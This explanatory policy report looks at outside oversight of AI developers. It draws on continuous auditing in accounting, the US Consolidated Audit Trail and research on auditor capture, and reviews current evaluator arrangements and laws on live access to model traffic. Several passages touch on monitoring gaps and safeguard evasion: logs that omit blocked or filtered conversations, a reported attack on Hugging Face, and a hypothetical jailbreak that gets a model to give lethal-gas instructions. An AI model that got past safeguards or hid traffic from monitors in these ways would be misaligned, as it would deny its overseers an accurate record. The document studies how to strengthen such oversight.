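Auditors in Peru and Italy checked selected projects by hand. Since the 1980s, accountants have tried to have software check all of a company's transactions as they happen. This monitoring has worked well inside companies, and checks of complete records have exposed violations that ordinary audits missed, but outside auditors have used it much less. The closest equivalent in finance to an outside feed of live traffic is a US database of stock market orders. It took twelve years to complete, and regulators receive its data more than a day late.

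### From audit modules to continuous assurance

In a traditional audit, the auditor tests a sample of the year's transactions after the year ends. By the 1980s, many companies kept their accounts in databases that changed all day and left fewer paper records to inspect later. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 1989) proposed embedded audit modules, which are pieces of auditing code inside the company's own software that copy out any transaction that breaks a rule.

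*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) describes a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that worked without adding code to the company's software. It took figures from reports that a large billing system already produced, compared them with expected values, and alerted auditors when the difference was too large. An auditor could use such a system to check, for example, that the same number of accounts entered and left a stage of billing.

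In 1999 a joint report by the Canadian and American institutes of accountants set the more ambitious goal of having independent auditors give written opinions on a company's information at the same time as the events it described, or shortly afterwards. A bank could then rely on an auditor's opinion of this week's figures when deciding on a loan. This is the idea behind continuous assurance, which replaces a yearly review with automated, nearly immediate checks of transactions and controls.

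### One invoice, from rule to follow-up

Suppose the pharmacy chain orders 500 boxes of medicine at $20 each. The warehouse records the arrival of 400 boxes, but the supplier sends an invoice for the full $10,000. The auditor has already written a rule:

payment ≤ boxes received × price ordered

The right-hand side is 400 × $20 = $8,000, so the invoice is $2,000 too high. The software records an exception, meaning a transaction that breaks a rule. Because the excess is above a limit the auditor set, say $500, the software also sends an alarm to the purchasing manager. If the manager doesn't explain the difference within three days, the software sends the alarm to the auditor.

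The software can flag the mismatch from three numbers, but a person has to find the cause. The auditor might discover that the other 100 boxes came on a second truck and the warehouse forgot to enter them, or that the clerk who approved the invoice also set up the supplier's bank account.

Software can also check settings instead of transactions. For instance, it can check every hour that the purchasing system still stops one employee from both adding a supplier and approving its invoices. The check takes a single query and can catch a wrong setting that could let through thousands of bad payments.

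### The Siemens pilot

The best-known trial took place at the engineering company Siemens. Alles, Brennan and colleagues built a system for the company's US internal IT audit department to monitor controls, like the setting in the last example (*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, 2018, first published in 2006). The system ran separately from Siemens' business software and had read-only access to it, so a fault in the auditors' system couldn't corrupt the company's records.

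To save money and time, the researchers kept close to the audit programme that Siemens had already approved. They still had to redesign parts of it to separate the steps software could carry out from those that required judgement. They concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's work can be written as formal rules.

The system could also send auditors too many alarms, so Alles and colleagues arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to whoever had the relevant role. If an administrator weakens a password setting that 300 offices share, auditors could receive 300 alarms, or one alarm about the shared setting with the offices listed underneath. An evaluator of a model could group alarms similarly, since one faulty update may cause hundreds of wrong doses.

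*Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing in SAP* describes the Siemens pilot as a proof of concept. The pilot showed that the method was practical, but not that it reduced errors or fraud.

Siemens announced a much larger project in July 2008, after a bribery scandal. According to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008), the system would analyse purchasing and payment data from 1,300 business units in 190 countries. These units used 800 installations of SAP's business software and 500 other systems. An executive at ACL, which supplied the monitoring software, said continuous monitoring might have spared Siemens the scandal. That is doubtful, because US authorities found that employees had disguised bribes with sham consulting contracts, which managers had approved. A rule can catch an unapproved payment, but it can't easily detect that an approved consultant did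 no real work.

### What researchers found in company records

Two later studies give better evidence of what automated checks can find. *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (Kogan, Alles and colleagues, 2014) applied two layers of checks to purchasing records from a large American healthcare provider. The first layer used fixed rules like the one for the invoice. The second used statistical models to predict, for example, how many goods should arrive given recent orders. The researchers planted errors in the data and measured how well the models found them. The models did better when the researchers corrected each error before making the next prediction, because uncorrected errors distorted later predictions. So checking data promptly can make the checks more accurate, though this was a simulation on old records.

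Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014), in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, examined purchasing at a large bank. They reconstructed the order in which employees had carried out the steps of each purchase, and found payments made without approval and purchases in which one person had done two jobs that the bank's rules keep separate. The bank's internal auditors had missed these violations when they examined the same data by their usual methods.

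The researchers got this result from stored logs. Their advantage came from examining every record and the sequence of steps, so an evaluator who could query last month's conversations might gain much of the same benefit.

### Why outside auditors held back

*Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms said they used some form of continuous auditing, and most of the rest planned to start soon. But a company with one automated monthly check might have counted itself as a user. Vasarhelyi and colleagues interviewed internal auditors at nine large organisations for a study published in 2012 and found that most of the organisations were still at an early stage.

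Internal auditors, who work for the company they examine, adopted continuous auditing before external auditors did. Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* defines it as a method that either group can use, but the external firms that the 1999 report focused on had several reasons to hesitate.

An internal auditor already has access to the company's systems and can ask a colleague to repair a broken connection. An external auditor needs permission from the client, which controls the systems and may change its software without warning, which can make a check stop working or raise false alarms.

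Cost is another obstacle for external auditors. An internal team builds a system for one company, which keeps the savings when the system catches a double payment. An external firm would have to connect to many clients' different systems, and its fee normally covers a yearly opinion. Large numbers of alarms are also riskier for an external firm, because investors who lose money could later sue it over an alarm it didn't investigate.

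Finally, the external auditor might end up auditing its own work. If managers rely on its software to catch overpayments, the software has become one of the company's controls, and the auditor has to judge whether those controls are adequate. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from designing financial information systems for the public companies they audit or doing their internal audits. Managers can avoid the conflict by running the check themselves while the auditor tests how well it works. An AI evaluator who develops a good test for wrong doses could likewise hand it to the developer and check the results on a separate sample.

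It is unclear how many companies use continuous auditing in 2026. Large audit firms now have software that can test every entry in a client's ledger, but external auditors still give their main opinion once a year. Auditors have therefore moved more readily toward checking all of a client's records than toward checking them continuously.

### Every order in the US stock market

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account of this "flash crash", partly because they had to combine records from many different sources. In *Government in the Dark*, SIFMA, an association of brokers and other financial firms, traces the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to that crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, ordered exchanges to plan the system in July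 2012 and approved their plan in November 2016, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete.

CAT follows each order from start to finish. Suppose a broker receives an order for 1,000 shares, sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, and then cancels 100. The broker and the exchanges report these events separately, and CAT links the reports into one history. An older system that the SEC still uses covers only completed trades, so it can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders they plan to cancel. A log of model traffic could have a similar gap if it left out requests that a safety filter blocked.

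The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. That is more than ten times what the 2016 plan expected. The SEC had estimated that CAT would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of cost-cutting, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. One cost-cutting measure lets the exchanges delete all data more than three years old.

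Brokers and exchanges have until 8 a.m. on the day after a trade to report it, so the data is not live. Regulators must receive the raw data before 8 a.m. on the second day, brokers must correct their errors by the third, and regulators get the corrected and linked version on the sixth. Regulators can use the data to investigate manipulation, but it arrives far too late for them to stop it.

Exchanges and brokers are responsible for stopping trouble as it happens, but in August 2012 the broker Knight Capital failed to do so. After a faulty software update, its system sent more than 4 million orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, so a live feed to the SEC might only have added another warning. The SEC later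 fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

### The dispute over investors' data

The original plan required CAT to collect investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020 and American investors' names and addresses in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the details they already held.

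CAT still gives each investor a code. The broker turns the investor's social security number into an intermediate code, and a separate part of CAT turns that into the final one. An investor who uses two brokers should get the same code at both, so regulators can follow the investor's trades without knowing who the person is. They have to ask a broker for the name.

The American Securities Association, a group representing brokers and advisers, also wants to abolish the codes. It argues that they create a permanent, searchable history of each person's trades in a system that must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*). The association points to an SEC employee who let her son see confidential case files, and he then posted a screenshot online. This happened in a different SEC database, so it isn't evidence that CAT has leaked.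 But it does show that keeping hackers out wouldn't remove the risk, because authorised users can misuse their access.

The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that it needs the codes to oversee trading. Other firms worry that without the codes, regulators would send brokers many more requests for customer records. SIFMA separately objects to the SEC using CAT data when writing major new rules. AI developers might similarly worry that a regulator would obtain conversations for safety checks and then use them to design other regulations.

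Codes could also let an evaluator follow the same users for months to study whether a chatbot makes them dependent on it. But they would protect those users' privacy less well than investors', because chats can reveal more about someone's family or health than a list of trades usually does.

### Who will run and pay for it

Brokers have also fought over the cost. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains that an appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement in July 2025 but left CAT in place. In March 2026 the SEC adopted a two-year replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged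 the new arrangement. SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026) addresses whether the court should block the fees until it decides the case, but it is unclear whether the court has ruled. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require CAT at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Congress would fund it, and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or its contractor (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The 29 exchanges and associations that now govern CAT would lose that role (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing rule remains in force in the meantime.

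### Trades and conversations compared

CAT proves that outsiders can receive records on an enormous scale, but trades are much easier to check than conversations.

| | US stock market orders | Model traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Fixed fields, such as price, quantity and time | Mostly free text, sometimes with images, files and tool calls |
| Rules | Laws and exchange rulebooks | Mainly the developer's own policies, which often call for judgement |
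| Who keeps records | Brokers and exchanges separately | Often only the developer, apart from the user's own copy |
| Personal details | Mostly in separate fields, which are easy to remove | Often throughout the text |
| Delay for outsiders | Up to two days for raw data, six for corrected data | No regular access |
| Rough processing cost | $1 per million events | $490 per million short conversations |

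The first cost is CAT's 2026 budget divided by its 2024 volume, and it excludes what brokers spend on reporting. The second comes from the 2024 estimate for Clio, Anthropic's summarising system. The figures aren't strictly comparable because one CAT event is much smaller than a conversation. CAT also doesn't need a model to read text.

A program can check whether a customer got a worse price than the best one available by comparing two numbers, but no field in a model's log records whether its answer to a worried parent was dangerous. Finance has hard cases too. Spoofing depends on the trader's intent, so investigators who find suspicious patterns of cancelled orders in CAT still need other evidence, such as the trader's messages.

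Some parts of model traffic do have fixed fields, and the Siemens approach should work well on those. Software could flag any change to a safety filter's threshold that lacks a recorded approval. A rule comparing each request's length with the type of server handling it could have found Claude's first misrouted requests in 2025. Gomez and colleagues think that ordinary IT audit skills transfer well to checks of logging, access and monitoring. They also expect the results of these checks to stay valid longer than those of tests of a model's behaviour, because the systems being checked change more slowly than models.

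CAT is also useful because two parties report the same event. If a broker reports sending 600 shares to an exchange that has no record of them, the report can't be matched and someone has to explain why. A developer's log usually has no such check, and a hash chain can't reveal conversations that never entered it. But when the pharmacy's software sends a question through the API, both the pharmacy and the developer can record a request number, and an evaluator could compare the two lists every day without reading any conversations. This could make omissions in business traffic much easier to detect, though the pharmacy would have to cooperate and the comparison would miss any requests that both companies hid.

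## Do evaluators stay independent when they depend on the company for access?

Evaluators often go easy on a company that chooses and pays them, and a large experiment in India shows that this effect can be strong. The evidence about working close to a company is more mixed. Some American bank examiners became too deferential to the banks they supervised, but other banks took more risks after their regulator closed its nearby offices. For evaluators of AI models, the greater danger is probably that the company can take away their access, because they have no right to it.

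### How an evaluator drifts

Capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards the interests of the body it oversees. It can happen without bribery, or even a conscious decision. Suppose an evaluator with a live feed finds that the pharmacy's assistant is giving more dangerous doses after an update. The developer replies that some doctors would accept half of those doses. The evaluator has to decide how strongly to word its report.

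If the developer pays the evaluator, the evaluator could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. An unpaid evaluator may feel nearly as much pressure if it can't work without the developer's permission. After months of daily contact, an evaluator's staff may also have come to trust the engineers' explanations, sometimes rightly, and some may hope to work for the developer one day.

Live access barely changes the pressure from payment, but it can make the other pressures on evaluators worse. An evaluator who tests a model through a public API can usually keep working after a dispute with the developer. If the evaluator relies on a live feed, the developer can switch it off, and the tools built around it become useless. Live data also raises questions that only the developer's engineers can answer, so the two groups may talk every day rather than twice a year. The developer would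 also like to hire people who have learned to use its monitoring systems.

On the other hand, live access can make an evaluator less dependent on what the company chooses to reveal. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for each set of transcripts. An evaluator who can query the logs doesn't need to stay on good terms with whoever selects the transcripts, and can check an engineer's explanations. But live access protects independence only if the developer can't restrict it when it dislikes the results. A limited feed with terms fixed for two years would probably protect independence better than a broad one that the developer can end at a week's notice.

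### The factories of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court-ordered scheme required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to it.

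| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineers who repeated a random 20% of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the usual system, a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories were breaking the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't. In response, the factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

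Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the change in system rather than from more honest auditors. The regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much the random assignment, the pooled fee or the checks would have achieved alone. It also provides little evidence about the effects of familiarity, because the auditors visited each factory for only a few days a year. Some AI evaluations would also be harder to check than pollution readings. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Counts of wrong doses are easier to check, because another evaluator can grade the same conversations.

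### Examiners with desks in the bank

US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks throughout the year. These resident examiners resemble embedded evaluators more closely than Gujarat's auditors do, because they read a bank's internal reports as it produces them and see its staff every day.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim interviewed its staff for the *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). They described supervisors who deferred to the banks and failed to press their concerns. One supervisor had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Beim also blamed the New York Fed's own culture, in which employees feared contradicting their bosses and watered down warnings until everyone could agree on them.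 An outside evaluator's staff could develop the same habits even if they never worked inside an AI company.

Interviews held after a disaster can't establish how much harm the closeness did. A later study, *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021), examined banks whose federal regulator had closed the field office that supervised them. Those banks paid out cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less.

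However, examiners visit banks from a field office rather than working inside them. These studies are good evidence for having nearby, attentive supervisors, but they don't settle whether an evaluator should work inside the company.

Research also suggests that the prospect of industry jobs may not make regulators lenient. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced bank regulators' careers and found that more of them left for private employers when enforcement was intense. The researchers think this fits better with banks paying for knowledge of complicated rules than with banks rewarding leniency. AI companies might likewise prefer to hire evaluators who are good at finding faults. But a developer working under voluntary agreements can invite a different evaluator next time more easily than a bank can choose a gentler regulator.

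### What evaluators receive from developers

In October 2026 Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its paid arrangement with Accenture doesn't fit that standard well, though Anthropic says the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet.

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that Accenture would create a business group built around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and Stanciuc reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fee. But a harsh report might hurt the business group that sells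 work with Claude, and its managers would notice.

Accounting has a precedent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. The extra fees gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client, though that doesn't prove they caused the audit failure.

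METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment from developers, but it does accept help in kind. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that companies have given METR free use of their models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks. Help in kind is a smaller inducement than a fee because nobody's salary depends on it, but a nonprofit might struggle to replace it.

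A developer might also want to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy. Still, an evaluator whose owners might sell to the developer has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it, because no audit fee would pay close to that much.

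### Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment

METR has criticised Anthropic in public while relying on it for access. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, that a survey on model use had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR much more access later that year, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

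The new access lasted from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal training figures, and spoke to researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR's staff didn't entirely agree.

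The finding was inconvenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had called for AI development to slow down. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. An evaluator without the private report could not have made that comparison.

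Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

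Anthropic's reason for redacting is plausible, since a competitor would want to know how the company doubled its pace. But the same document can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact, and outsiders can't tell which one a redaction covers.

METR accepted worse terms for an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That review relied entirely on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained less that a competitor could use. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but the company then has more legitimate reasons to keep that evidence from the public.

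This problem might be less severe for evidence from customer traffic. How often a model recommends dangerous doses reveals little about how the developer trained it. A contract could therefore let the developer remove personal details and security weaknesses from a report, but not failure rates.

### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI also has redaction rights, although its assessors can say when the redactions weaken their work.

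| Evaluator and company | What the company may keep out of the report | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | Any part, or all of it | METR reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
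| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". This right makes a silent cover-up harder, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

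OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly addresses this dependence. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so executives can't use a redaction to hide a finding from it. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, so it doesn't replace an outside reader.

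The rules on employees' statements are stricter. Apollo Research can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it (OpenAI calls this an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip. But suppose an engineer mentions that a spam filter is removing conversations about medicines before they reach the log. Asking OpenAI to confirm this could reveal that someone had talked, and in a small team it might be obvious who. An evaluator with query access could look for the missing conversations without mentioning the engineer. This is one of the better arguments for giving evaluators access to records as well as people.

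Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when attackers could exploit the problem, but without a firm deadline, OpenAI could block publication indefinitely.

### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact.

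OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it found a pattern of misconduct. It hasn't given details or linked the dismissals to METR or the attack. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three published a letter on 8 October disputing this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before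 sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

The public evidence doesn't show whose account is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a breach of confidentiality without repeating the secret, and no company can let each employee decide what outsiders should know. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI fired him for how he did his job as its contact with an evaluator. His former colleagues would have good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. Those who believe his account may do so even if it is wrong. According to the letter, current employees are already afraid to speak up.

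The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The agreements it signed that month were narrower than Altman had promised in September, though there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

The case also complicates the usual worry about staff moving from evaluators to developers. Korbak came to OpenAI after working at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni had worked at Apollo Research. Former evaluators inside a company know what outsiders need and may argue for giving it to them. To protect such people, a developer could agree with the evaluator on written rules for what staff may discuss before the work starts, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

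### Remedies and their limits

The Gujarat results strongly support pooled funding. Developers could each pay a fixed share of their revenue into a fund that hires the evaluators, much as Peru's levy paid for its auditors. The fund should also buy the evaluators' computing, so they don't have to ask the developer for it. But evaluators would still fear losing access. METR takes no fee from Anthropic and still needs its permission to see anything, so whoever ran the fund would also need some control over access.

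Random assignment is harder to copy, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, so Goodfire couldn't simply swap places with Transluce. Random assignment would work better for a routine task, such as grading medical conversations. If ten firms could do this reliably and pass the security checks, the fund could pick one by lottery each quarter.

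A cooling-off period stops evaluators from taking a job with the company straight after examining it. US law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In such a small field, a long ban might do more harm than good by deterring talented people from becoming evaluators. The evidence that examiners trade leniency for jobs is weak, so a short ban is probably enough, as long as evaluators must also disclose any job talks and step aside during them.

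Rotating evaluators addresses the risk that they become too familiar with the company. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, which provides a natural test of rotation. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed the gap mainly to the states' concern for their local economies, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that state examiners wanted jobs at the banks. The difference in leniency could be measured only because both groups examined the same banks.

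But an evaluator needs months to learn how a developer's logs work, and frequent rotation loses that knowledge. Replacing a third of the team each year, while keeping its tools and notes, would preserve most of it. For now, evaluators are more likely to leave too early than to stay too long. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should be too short for familiarity to do much harm, although Beim's supervisor thought three weeks was long enough for it to do harm.

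Using several evaluators at once makes it more awkward for a developer to drop the harshest one, but this benefit depends on giving them overlapping work. OpenAI's assessors mostly study different subjects, so their reports may never contradict each other. If two evaluators graded the same 1,000 conversations without seeing each other's answers, a large difference between their grades would show that at least one of them was wrong. A developer could still give more work to the gentler evaluator, which is another reason to let someone else choose the evaluators.

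Finally, a separate body could inspect the evaluators. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, but some countries did not let it inspect theirs. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US according to whether the board could inspect them. Those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

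An inspector of AI evaluators could regrade a random fifth of their decisions, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Suppose an evaluator approved 1,000 of the assistant's answers, and 50 of them were dangerous. The inspector would find 10 of those 50 on average, and almost certainly at least one. If only 5 were dangerous, the inspector would have about a one in three chance of finding none. Such checks are good at exposing an evaluator who is regularly too lenient, but they can easily miss one who does the company a single favour.

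Other scientists could do some of this inspecting if evaluators published their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publication would make it easier to recognise competent evaluators and harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, whose own work would then be exposed to more criticism. The Anthropic assessment shows how much a company may redact even when the evaluator wants to publish. An inspector would therefore need the unredacted evidence, which for live traffic would mean letting another group of people read some users' conversations.

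## Who could require live access, and what should an evaluator do on finding a danger?

None of the main laws on advanced AI in Europe or the United States requires developers to give outside evaluators live access to production traffic. The bill in Congress that comes closest would let a licensed evaluator demand a company's records, probably including its logs, but only to assess catastrophic risks. For now, an evaluator that finds a danger can do little more than its contract with the developer allows.

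### What the laws and pledges demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, which could include figures from production traffic. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act mentions access through an API and to source code for these tests, but not access to conversations. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, let authorities ask for a system's logs. In 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027.

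Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has refused to sign. The Code calls for outside evaluations and for monitoring after release. To help with the monitoring, developers give outside evaluators free access to the released model, its reasoning text and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can keep testing the model, but they don't see what the public asks it.

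California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Developers must say to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face triggered no mandatory report, because SB 53's definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

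The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". On request, each developer would have to give that organization access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs for its assessments and "ongoing monitoring". Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

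An evaluator could probably use this power to get production logs if it needed them to assess a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, an attack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The pharmacy assistant's 600 wrong doses a day wouldn't qualify, regardless of how many children fell ill.

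The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page pledge that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The company therefore monitors the traffic itself. An outsider could hardly assess that monitoring without seeing some logs, but the Accord doesn't promise access to them.

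| Law or pledge | Must outsiders get production traffic? | Is their access continuous? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only the Commission, if it asks and needs it | No | In force; the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | No | They can keep testing the model | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| SB 53 | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
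| RAISE Act | No | No | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, for catastrophic risks | On request, with a report at least every six months | Not law |
| White House Accord | It doesn't say | It doesn't say | Signed, with no legal force |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text would have stopped states from making their own rules on these subjects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since revised it, and that it now has two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire their auditors. They have also set dates in January for control standards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will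 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). It would make sense for those standards to settle what the auditors may see.

### Following one alarm

Suppose a new way of wording a request gets past a model's safeguards and spreads on social media. The model now gives people working instructions for making a lethal gas. An evaluator with query access normally finds about 30 suspicious conversations on this subject a day, and one morning its program finds 400. (The figures are invented.)

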